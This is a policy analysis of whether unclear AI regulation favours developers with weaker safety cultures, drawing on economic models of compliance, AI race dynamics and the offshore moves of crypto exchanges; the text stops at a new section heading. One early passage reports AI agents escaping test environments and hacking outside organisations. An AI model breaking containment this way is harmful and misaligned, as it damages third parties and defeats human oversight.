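# Does regulatory uncertainty move frontier AI toward developers with weaker safety cultures?

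## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and governments have only recently begun to write rules for them. The European Union passed its AI Act, a general law on AI, in 2024. The US federal government has acted mainly through executive orders and export controls. The meaning of these rules is often unclear, and some people worry that developers who take the law seriously will wait or withdraw, while others who care less about rules, and perhaps less about danger, take their place.

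In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models, including Claude Fable 5, over a security concern it did not disclose. In August five US senators argued in a letter that customers who cannot predict whether they will keep access to an American model "will plan around that uncertainty", and that some will hedge by adopting Chinese models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators did not quite ask whether the frontier would then move to less careful developers. The dangers they listed in Chinese systems were censorship, espionage, theft of intellectual property and insecure supply chains, which are different from careless development.

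### Four kinds of regulatory uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule requires, whom it covers, how authorities will enforce it or whether it will change. A developer can face any one of these uncertainties without the others.

Scope is unclear when a developer cannot tell whether a rule covers it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October, so a company running such tests today cannot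 be sure whether the Act applies to them.

The difficulty predates the Act. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "could", because a developer may have to decide whether the law covers a model before anyone knows what the model can do.

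Uncertainty can also come from an unclear standard, where the developer knows that the rule applies but not what would satisfy it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) contrast a principle, such as that frontier systems should be "safe and secure", with a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules give more certainty but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, so Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mostly with principles and become more specific as good practice emerges. Some vagueness is therefore deliberate, and *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) goes further, arguing that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and, within limits, should not want to, because the uncertainty forces regulators, companies and engineers to negotiate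 what an abstract requirement means in practice.

Enforcement is unpredictable when nobody outside the government can tell whether, when or how it will act. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the Trump administration's approach in June as a series of interventions aimed at particular companies, with few published standards. In their letter, the senators asked which officials judge a model's risk and under what legal authority, what would lead them to lift a restriction, and how a company could contest one.

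Finally, future law may be uncertain even where current law is clear. Axios noted that in the same month, Congress was stalled on AI ahead of the midterm elections while the administration was trying to override state AI laws. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus, a disputed package of changes to EU digital law, contained many provisions changing the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programs for testing AI systems. A company planning a model that will take many months to build has to guess which rules will apply when the model is ready.

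### Strictness, missing rules and differences between countries

Strictness is how burdensome a rule is to obey, regardless of how clear it is. A firm may understand a country's rules and leave because it dislikes them. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, uses "regulatory flight" for organisations that avoid a region because its restrictions are more stringent. It lists separately the projects that slow down because nobody can interpret the rules.

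Companies also seem to distinguish unpredictable regulation from burdensome regulation. According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives at frontier companies told Politico that Trump's ad hoc oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and the industry was now asking for formal rules. This is weak evidence about what they would do, since executives have reasons to complain about any regime they are under. Still, the industry had previously complained about burden, and this complaint is about unpredictability. Austria wants to attract American laboratories to the EU on similar reasoning, that the law there is heavier but more stable. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that stable law can make up for a lack of American computing power.

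The effects of a rule's cost and of uncertainty about the rule are hard to separate, because uncertainty matters more when the rule is costly. A vague rule with a trivial penalty changes little. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, so a company could lose a lot by misjudging the Act's scope. A firm that drops a project under such a rule is reacting to both the cost and the uncertainty. Separating them requires asking what the firm would have done if the authorities had clarified the rule without changing its cost.

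An absence of rules is different from regulatory uncertainty. If no statute exists and officials reliably leave developers alone, developers know what to expect. In mid-2026, the United States had no clear national AI rules from Congress, and developers faced a great deal of uncertainty because officials intervened anyway.

Firms may also move because one country's rules are milder than another's, even when both sets of rules are clear. Choosing where to be based or regulated because of the rules there is called jurisdiction shopping. Moving does not exempt a firm from a market-access rule, which applies to any product sold or used in a territory, wherever it comes from. The firm can only comply, change the product or stay out of the market.

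### Safety culture and legal caution

Safety culture is an organisation's habits and priorities in finding, reporting and reducing the dangers of its work, even when this delays the work or costs money. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and it spread without an agreed meaning. To give it one, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), by the same group, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". This depends both on managers, who set up a framework of responsibilities, resources and audits, and on how staff respond to it. The group insisted that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

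Chernobyl shows why obedience to rules is a poor measure of safety culture. According to *Chernobyl*, an account of the accident's lessons by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, the operators put their reactor into a state that virtually guaranteed an accident. In doing so, they did not violate a number of vital operating policies, because nobody had set those policies out.

Recent writing on AI has adopted both the idea and this warning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes safety culture as a "permitting frame" that makes it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety demands it. In its account, the junior pilot must still act, and a company cannot install a safety culture like software.

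All this makes safety culture hard to see from outside. The IAEA's group accepted that attitudes are intangible and proposed to judge them by outward signs. It also expected every organisation that read a description of a good safety culture to reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore wrote a long series of questions for organisations to ask themselves, but using them requires access to the organisation and candid answers.

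Outsiders usually lack direct evidence of an AI company's safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their published policies, and gave one of them 10% for risk culture because the only relevant passage was a plan to update its measures over time. The low score may reflect the company's culture or only how it wrote its policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors also judge whether a company actively looks for hidden faults before they cause an incident. Specialists don't agree on a standard for safety culture either. *What is safety culture?*, guidance from the British rail safety body RSSB, acknowledges that no universal definition or model exists.

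Legal caution, a firm's reluctance to act when it might be breaking the law, is easier to observe than safety culture and easy to confuse with it. A company with a large legal department might delay a product for a year over a copyright question but show little concern about whether its model deceives the people testing it. A small laboratory of worried researchers might test its models very thoroughly without ever consulting a lawyer.

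### Three responses and five steps

A developer that finds the rules unclear can wait or follow the strictest reading. Three other responses would change where frontier AI comes from or who controls it. The developer can move its base to another country. It can stay where it is and carry out an offshore training run, which means training a model in a country that is neither its own nor the one where it will sell the model, at least partly because of the law. Or it can change how it releases the model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, so the developer can correct mistakes later and a government can order it to shut off access. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and a government cannot have those copies withdrawn later.

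*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats it as normal and rational for regulated firms to shift work across borders or replace a regulated practice with a less visible one. However, it attributes these responses to the strictness of rules whose obligations grow with the assessed risk, so the responses alone are not evidence that unclear rules cause firms to move work elsewhere.

The claim that uncertainty leaves more of the frontier to less careful developers describes a selection effect, a change in who is active in a field as opposed to a change in how each actor behaves. It holds only if all of the following are true:

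1. Uncertainty changes what developers do, and not just what they complain about.
2. Legally cautious firms hold back more than other firms.
3. Legal caution goes with a strong safety culture, so that the firms holding back are also the more careful ones.
4. The business they give up passes to other developers, and does not vanish or wait for them to return.
5. This happens at the frontier, and not only in the routine use of cheaper models.

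Regulatory uncertainty may have little effect on frontier developers, in which case the causal chain fails at an early step. Schuett and colleagues preferred broad principles partly because they assumed that these developers can handle it, since the companies have millions of customers and are worth billions. If so, uncertainty may cost them some legal fees and change little else. But this is only an assumption, and it concerns the mild uncertainty that comes with broad principles, which is less harsh than an order that takes effect the same day.

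The causal chain can also break at its last step, between lost business and a shift in the frontier. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analytics to Chinese open-weight models. American laboratories would lose revenue, and enough lost revenue might eventually slow their research. But using a cheaper model for routine analytics does not put its developer at the frontier.

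### Who makes the claim, and who doubts it

Hardly anyone argues the whole chain from regulatory uncertainty to developers with weaker safety cultures. The senators argue that uncertainty leads to lost customers, and the executives who spoke to Politico complain of much the same uncertainty. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, made a version of the argument about strictness rather than uncertainty. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported his warning that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the country's race with China. Anthropic comes closest to the claim about safety. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing dangerous capabilities, it argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But Anthropic is describing the effect of a voluntary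 pause, not an unclear law, and adds that the situation has not yet arisen.

Among the doubters, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, but agreed that Washington's unpredictability makes matters worse. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the wider belief that a country must give up safety oversight to keep its lead. Abiri accepts that uncertain liability paralyses firms, and concludes that they need clear rules rather than fewer rules.

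### Four questions for each case

The histories of other industries that went through something similar can test the chain, provided we ask the same questions about each: what was unclear, which of the four kinds of uncertainty it was, who moved, and who gained. The firms that gained may not be the ones that moved, since a company may leave a market and a rival that never moved may pick up its customers.

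Were the firms that moved or gained ground less careful than those they displaced? Evidence on this has to be independent of the move itself, such as accidents, audits or how the firms treated known hazards. Calling firms careless because they left would be circular.

Strict rules could also drive firms away, so an answer has to separate the effect of strictness from that of uncertainty. The best evidence would come from a rule that the authorities clarified without making it easier to comply with. If firms return after the clarification, uncertainty was probably keeping them away. If they stay away, the burden of complying is the more likely reason. Governments seldom change one thing at a time, so most cases will provide weaker evidence.

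## Why unclear rules might favour less careful developers

Most of the theory relevant to this claim predates frontier AI and was written with railways, polluting factories and ordinary investment projects in mind. It is mostly about how unclear law changes what a firm does. Showing whether unclear law also changes which firms remain in an industry requires a different kind of model.

### How one firm responds to a blurred standard

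Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied how a single firm behaves in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

In a simple version of the model, a firm chooses a level of care, x. Care costs c(x), which rises as the firm takes more of it. The chance that a court or regulator will hold the firm liable is p(x), which falls as the firm takes more care, and the penalty is D. The firm picks the x that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

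c(x) + p(x)D

If the standard is clear, p(x) drops from 1 to 0 at the required level of care, and the firm takes exactly that much care, provided this costs less than the penalty. If the standard is unclear, p(x) falls gradually, and the firm keeps adding care as long as another unit costs less than it saves in expected penalties. The amount of care it takes therefore depends much more on how steeply p(x) falls than on how high it is.

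Suppose that a unit of care costs 1, the penalty for taking less care than the law requires is 100, and the right amount of care is 50 units. A firm that knows the law requires 50 will take 50. If the firm knows only that the requirement follows a bell curve centred on 50, its choice depends on how wide the curve is. With a standard deviation of 10, its cheapest choice is about 67 units, because a modest margin greatly reduces its chance of a penalty. With a standard deviation of 50, another unit of care never saves the firm as much as it costs, so its cheapest choice is to take no care at all. Greater uncertainty can therefore move a firm from taking too much care to taking too little, even though the requirement is equally likely to be above or below 50 in both cases.

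Calfee and Craswell also modelled penalties that grow with the harm a firm causes, and found two opposing effects. A firm that might escape liability takes less care because it does not expect to pay for all the harm it risks. But more care also raises its chance of escaping liability, which gives it a reason to take more. This second effect is strong when a firm that falls just short of the legal standard must pay the full penalty. It disappears when the firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, because falling just short then costs almost nothing. Risk aversion pushes firms toward too much care. Firms are most likely to take too little care when the right level would cut the risk of an accident almost to zero, which may well be true of catastrophic failures of frontier models.

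An order that takes a whole model off the market is a heavy penalty even for a developer that falls just short of the rules. It should make developers very cautious, but only if they can tell which precautions would reduce their risk of receiving one. Because the security concern behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic was undisclosed, other developers learned that the penalty was real but very little about how to avoid it. In the model's terms, p(x) was high but nearly flat, so a firm would gain little from extra care.

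### Which firms go ahead

Firms also have to decide whether to start a project. Suppose a project is worth 10 to any firm, a sanction would cost 100, and the true probability of a sanction is 12%. The expected cost of the sanction is 12, so the project loses 2 on average and no firm should start it. However, no firm knows the true probability, and five firms' lawyers estimate it differently.

| Firm | Estimated chance of sanction | Profit the firm expects | Decision | True average result |
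|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | +4 | goes ahead | −2 |
| B | 9% | +1 | goes ahead | −2 |
| C | 12% | −2 | stays out | 0 |
| D | 15% | −5 | stays out | 0 |
| E | 18% | −8 | stays out | 0 |

The average of the five estimates is exactly right, but each firm acts on its own estimate. A and B underestimated the risk, so they go ahead, and each loses 2 on average. If the authorities had published the true figure, all five firms would have stayed out.

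Uncertainty can also reduce the number of firms that go ahead. If the project were worth 14, all five firms would go ahead with a known risk of 12%, but uncertainty would deter D and E. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the number, the firms that go ahead are those with the lowest estimates of legal risk. The sanction need not be a fine. *To Build or Not to Build?* lists product liability, lawsuits and worries about individual legal responsibility among the reasons people hold back from AI projects.

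Auction theorists call the same pattern the winner's curse. If many bidders guess the value of an item and their guesses are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high and will overpay. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extended this to actions that affect everyone. When any one of several people can take an action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will take it only if they think it would do more good than harm, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens, even if all of them mean well.

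In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm, and each of N agents estimates V with a random error. The probability that at least one agent goes ahead with a harmful action is 1 − F(−V)^N, where F(−V) is the probability that one agent's error is too small to make the action look worthwhile. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

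The problem created by unclear law is closer to the winner's curse than to the unilateralist's curse. In describing the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, while firms A and B seek profit and are the first to suffer from their mistake. The unilateralist's curse applies when a project also endangers outsiders and one developer alone can cause the harm.

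Bostrom and colleagues also describe how a rational agent would correct for the curse. It would estimate what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably, and would act only if the apparent benefit were larger than it would otherwise require. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. If Firm B sees three well-advised rivals hold back, it has reason to suspect that it has misread the law. Frontier developers are few enough to watch one another and make this correction, although a firm in a hurry may prefer to think that its rivals are timid.

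Bostrom and colleagues point out that deferring to national law does not remove the curse, because the country with the most favourable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it. The bias reverses when any one party can block an action, because the most pessimistic party then decides. For example, if a developer will release a model only when every large market permits it, any one of those markets can block the release.

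Boldness can also be useful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses the original paper's concession that the historical record may not favour conformity. A firm that tests an unclear law in court can settle its meaning for everyone else, including more careful firms.

### Legal boldness is not carelessness

The example doesn't show that A and B test their products less thoroughly than the other three. They may have better lawyers. A firm may also go ahead because it has less to lose. If a foreign company with few assets in the country could lose only 50, its expected sanction at the true risk of 12% would be 6, so it would be sensible to pursue a project worth 10. The conclusion that unclear law favours careless firms depends on a further assumption that legally cautious firms tend to be the ones with strong safety cultures.

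A short formula shows how much depends on this. Give every firm one score for safety culture and another for legal caution, and scale both so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Assume that the two scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line with random scatter around it. The correlation ρ (rho) measures the relationship. It is positive if legally cautious firms tend to have strong safety cultures, zero if the two are unrelated and negative if legally cautious firms tend to have weak ones. Now suppose that unclear rules keep out every firm whose legal caution is above a threshold t. The average safety culture of the firms that stay active is

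−ρφ(t)/Φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of firms whose legal caution is below t, which are the firms that stay active. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is how far the average legal caution of active firms falls below the average for all firms, and multiplying it by ρ gives the corresponding difference in safety culture.

At t = 0, half the firms drop out and the ratio is about 0.80. If ρ is 0.5, the average safety culture of the remaining firms is −0.40, about the level of a firm that ranks above only a third of the original field. If ρ is zero, the average does not change, however many firms leave. If ρ is −0.3, the average rises to +0.24, so the remaining firms are more careful on average than the original field. Greater uncertainty makes the effect larger but cannot change its direction. At t = −1, where only 16% of firms stay active, a ρ of 0.5 gives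 an average of −0.76.

The formula describes a large population of firms, but the frontier has only a handful. If three firms remain active at t = 0 and ρ is 0.5, chance alone would move their average safety culture by about 0.5 in either direction, which is more than the effect. The average also gives every firm equal weight, even if one builds most of the leading models.

Managers who dislike risk of any kind might be slow both to break the law and to release a dangerous model, which would make ρ positive. But ρ could also be negative, because a developer with thorough tests may be confident of meeting any reasonable standard and go ahead while less careful rivals worry.

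A careful developer has some grounds for that confidence because of how regulators choose their targets. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) explains that a regulator with limited resources may pursue the worst violations first because they are easier to prove and may bring larger penalties. A careful firm that misreads the law is likely to commit only a minor violation, so the regulator is less likely to pursue it. Determining the size and sign of ρ requires evidence about real firms.

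### Waiting, lawyers and voluntary standards

A cautious firm that holds back may only be waiting for better information. In their 1994 book on investment, Dixit and Pindyck emphasise that most investments are irreversible, which makes waiting for such information valuable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a widget factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

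Legal uncertainty can give an AI developer a reason to delay investing, just as uncertainty about the future price of widgets can give a firm a reason to delay building a widget factory. A developer cannot recover the money it has spent on computing power for a training run, and next year's rules may determine whether it can sell the model. Pindyck concluded that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives or interest rates do.

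Waiting is worth less when a rival may enter the market first. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a review of this research, treats a competitor's expected arrival as an added cost of waiting. In Pindyck's example, waiting a year stops being worthwhile once the chance that a rival will take the whole market in that time exceeds about 22%. Frontier developers may well see their chances of losing ground as higher than that. If so, even legally cautious developers will be reluctant to wait, and uncertainty will do little to change which developers are active. But a cautious developer that waits anyway will lose more in a race than it would without one.

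How long the uncertainty lasts also matters. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-See*, models firms that expect a single change in tax policy but do not know what it will be. They stop investing until they find out, then carry out the postponed projects, which produces a temporary boom. Firms that wait may therefore catch up if the law eventually becomes clear and their rivals have not gained a permanent lead. Abiri doubts that leads in AI last, noting that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads are that brief, a developer could wait a few months and still catch up.

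Large firms can also cope by paying for legal work. In the earlier example, a project worth 10 carries a 12% chance of a sanction of 100. If a legal programme costing 9 cut that chance to 4%, the project would lose 3 on average instead of 2, so a small firm would stay out either way. A firm ten times larger, with a project worth 100 and a possible sanction of 1,000, would lose 20 without the programme but gain 51 with it. The larger firm benefits because it spreads a fixed cost over a bigger business, which may help explain why some large companies gained ground under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Size and safety culture are separate traits, so this mechanism could favour careful or careless developers.

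Legal uncertainty can harm even large firms with good lawyers. Baker and Raskolnikov explain why in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. When penalties grow with the size of a violation, a firm that turns out to have missed the standard by a wide margin pays more, but one that turns out to have exceeded it by a wide margin earns nothing extra, so they are not surprised that large, well-advised corporations ask for clear rules, even less favourable ones. According to the paper's abstract, however, risk-neutral firms benefit from more legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved their plans. Uncertainty may therefore do less damage under a licensing system than under one that punishes firms afterwards.

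Careful firms can also follow a published voluntary standard and keep records of their tests, hoping that a regulator or court will later accept this as proof of reasonable care. Suppose this lowers firm D's estimate of its legal risk from 15% to 9%. A project worth 10 now looks profitable to D, as long as following the standard costs less than 1. The cost could plausibly be that low for a developer that already runs the tests and only needs to document them, but a careless developer would have to build a testing programme first. Vague law might then give careful firms an advantage, especially in the negotiations over its meaning that *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* describes, where developers with good tests have something to offer. Following the standard gives no protection if officials ignore the tests when they decide whether to intervene.

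### A race without a regulator

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models the fear that careful developers will lose a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success, from not at all (e = 0) to as much as a disaster (e = 1).

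If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ ≥ en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Surprisingly, the model gives a higher risk for two teams, 67% instead of 50%, when each knows its own capability but not the other's.

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not justify unclear law. It has no law or regulator, and the uncertainty it studies is about how capable the teams are. It also cannot show careless teams replacing careful ones, because no team has its own safety culture. Each team chooses its level of safety strategically, and teams in the same position choose the same level. If unclear law drove two of five teams out of the race, the risk in the no-information version of the model would fall from 80% to 67%. The claim that uncertainty makes the frontier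 more dangerous depends on teams differing in how careful they are.

The model also suggests that unclear law could do harm by shrinking the leader's lead. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6. If a legal dispute slows the leader until its lead is 0.2, its safety level also drops to 0.2. The frontier then becomes more dangerous even though the same developer still leads, because that developer takes less care.

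### Moving abroad and the rules of the market

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe a game between governments and companies in *AI regulation*. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with milder rules while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with some firms complying while others evade, or with companies leaving the market.

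Digital services are easy to move between countries. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then showed snippets to users in Europe. But governments can respond by changing the law. After a US court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, partly because companies anticipate such responses.

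When countries compete, a government may offer lenient rules to attract companies and leave other countries to bear the harm. The outcome depends on how far national policies diverge and how much companies would lose by making a separate product for each market. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to be fragmented, with occasional cooperation between countries.

In Lancieri and colleagues' basic game, companies know the rules and compare the burden of each with the cost of escaping it, so the game explains why companies flee strict rules. Legal uncertainty appears only when Lancieri and colleagues turn to AI and note that doubts about how far EU copyright law reaches may encourage developers to train their models elsewhere. They do not classify firms by safety culture, and they attribute evasion to how easily a firm can move its business.

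Uncertainty can be added to the last step of the game. Suppose that complying costs a company 5 and moving abroad costs 2, but the company will also have to comply if the government later extends its law abroad. Moving is then cheaper on average only if the chance of an extension is below 60%. Companies that think an extension unlikely will leave and the others will stay, so those that leave will again tend to be the legally bolder ones. The new country also has to stay lenient. In a summary of their work, Lancieri and colleagues read a January 2025 executive order as a sign that the United States was offering AI companies a low-regulation home. A company that moved there because of that order would have found officials intervening against particular developers by mid-2026.

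Anderljung and colleagues also warned, in their proposal for regulating frontier AI, that regulation could be counterproductive if developers moved to places with "less onerous rules". That concern is about how strict the rules are. They mentioned regulatory uncertainty separately, as something that can slow innovation.

They proposed a market-access rule, which would apply to the models people in a territory can use. They reasoned that people are unlikely to move to another country to get a different model, and that companies want their business. Such rules can spread, because a company that finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. This pattern is known as the California effect or the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues doubt this will happen with AI, because governments see too much at stake to let another country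 set the rules.

A market-access rule removes much of the reason to relocate, but it does not make the law clearer. If nobody knows what the rule requires, the five firms in the earlier example face the same 12% risk wherever they are based. A and B will enter the market and the other three will stay out, so the market still favours firms willing to take legal risks, even if none of them relocates. The rule also has limited reach over models that a developer trains abroad and does not offer in the territory. If such a model escapes during testing or someone steals a copy, it can still cause harm there.

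## Crypto exchanges that moved offshore and those that stayed

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars. Crypto exchanges let people trade digital tokens, and most also hold their customers' tokens and cash. FTX had its headquarters in the Bahamas, and several industry leaders said that unclear American law had pushed customers toward companies like it. Their argument closely resembles the claim that regulatory uncertainty moves frontier AI toward developers with weaker safety cultures.

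### Did securities law cover crypto tokens?

Anyone who offers a security, such as a share or a bond, to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. A marketplace for securities must generally register too. The legal definition of a security includes an "investment contract". Under the test the Supreme Court set in *SEC v. Howey* (1946), an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

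A token fits this test easily if a company sells it and promises to build a network that will make it valuable, because buyers are relying on the company's efforts. The test is harder to apply when no company controls the token, or when someone buys it from a stranger on an exchange rather than from the company that created it.

In 2017 the SEC concluded that tokens sold by The DAO were securities. It then applied the Howey test to other tokens mostly through enforcement actions, according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), a joint statement by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Critics called this "regulation by enforcement" because companies had to work out the law from lawsuits against their competitors rather than from rules published in advance.

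Coinbase, the largest American exchange, petitioned the SEC for rules in July 2022. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity from SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025), the SEC took almost a year and a half to refuse and gave its reasons in one paragraph. It said it disagreed that existing law was unworkable for tokens, had other priorities, and preferred to proceed step by step. By the time it refused, it had also sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange.

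The courts did not settle the matter. In March 2024 the judge in the Coinbase lawsuit ruled that the SEC had given the company "fair notice" that it would treat tokens on its platform as securities, the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. In January 2025 an appeals court told the SEC to explain properly why it had refused to write rules, but it too found that the 2017 report had given sufficient notice, according to Steptoe's *Crypto Wine and Ill Fitting Regulatory Bottles*. One of the appeal judges, Stephanos Bibas, was much more critical, writing that the SEC keeps suing crypto companies for breaking the law, "yet it will not tell them how to comply" (quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Third Circuit Coinbase Decision Pressures SEC on Crypto Rulemaking*, 2025). Trial judges also disagreed about token sales on exchanges. In July 2023 one New York federal judge held that the company Ripple had not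 sold securities when it sold its token to anonymous buyers on exchanges, and within weeks another judge of the same court rejected that reasoning.

### FTX goes to the Bahamas

FTX moved to the Bahamas from Hong Kong, not from the United States. Sam Bankman-Fried had started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in California, but he launched FTX in 2019 after moving to Hong Kong.

FTX first looked for a licence in Antigua, where it registered a company in April 2019. Antigua's regulators "didn't quite understand the business model" and never licensed the exchange, the country's prime minister later said, according to BQ Prime's *One Of FTX's Biggest Victims Could Be The Bahamas' Finance Reputation*. The Bahamas was more welcoming. After a hurricane and the pandemic badly damaged its economy, it passed the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (DARE) Act in 2020 to attract crypto companies.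 The Act put exchanges, token issuers and custodians under one regulator, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, which aimed to register applicants within 30 days. An executive at the parent company of OKX, another exchange with a Bahamian licence, contrasted this single regulator with what the executive counted as 58 authorities in the United States.

FTX's Bahamian subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, received approval in September 2021, and FTX moved its headquarters to the Bahamas the same month. Bankman-Fried said he wanted clarity, and in Forkast's *Crypto on the beach* he complained of mixed signals from Hong Kong and more than half of the world's jurisdictions. He praised the Bahamas for having rules on derivatives as well as ordinary trading.

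Bankman-Fried also wanted to travel. Hong Kong made even fully vaccinated arrivals from the United States and most of Europe quarantine for 21 days, and Blockworks' *Bankman-Fried Says FTX No Longer Calls Hong Kong 'Home'. Here's Why* describes FTX as the first high-profile business to leave over the rules. He mentioned the Bahamas' other attractions less. The country doesn't tax company profits, and Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Fortune that it would have allowed FTX to offer highly leveraged derivatives that the United States would not.

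The licence let the Bahamian regulator see only part of the business. BQ Prime reports that the regulator had no jurisdiction over FTX's parent company or Alameda, and so did not know that Bankman-Fried was using customers' money to cover Alameda's trading losses. The DARE Act did require FTX to have effective arrangements for protecting that money. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

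### Binance, Coinbase and Kraken

Binance, the world's largest exchange, started in China in 2017 and left within months, when the Chinese government banned crypto exchanges. It moved to Japan, then announced a move to Malta, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, eventually said that it had no headquarters. In 2021, Forkast found it registered in the Cayman Islands, where it was already in trouble with the authorities.

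In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering, money-transmission licences and sanctions, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned. None of these offences depended on whether a token was a security. Even on that disputed question, Binance's staff seem to have had few doubts about the company's legal position. In a 2018 message quoted in a separate SEC lawsuit, its chief compliance officer told a colleague that Binance was operating as an unlicensed securities exchange in the United States.

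The American exchanges Coinbase and Kraken stayed and fought. Kraken paid $30 million in February 2023 to settle one SEC case, and the SEC sued it again that November for running an unregistered exchange. Coinbase also hedged by expanding offshore. The Block's *U.S. crypto firms set sail to Bermuda* (2023) reports that Coinbase obtained a Bermudian licence in spring 2023 and opened an offshore derivatives exchange a few weeks later, while the SEC was preparing its lawsuit. But a compliance officer at Bitstamp, a competitor, told The Block that a company that wants to serve the US market has to work with US regulators.

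Coinbase's efforts to follow the law may even have made its position worse. Before listing a token, it scored how likely the token was to count as a security, and the SEC used those scores in its complaint to argue that Coinbase had known the risks.

### Did unclear rules send customers to FTX?

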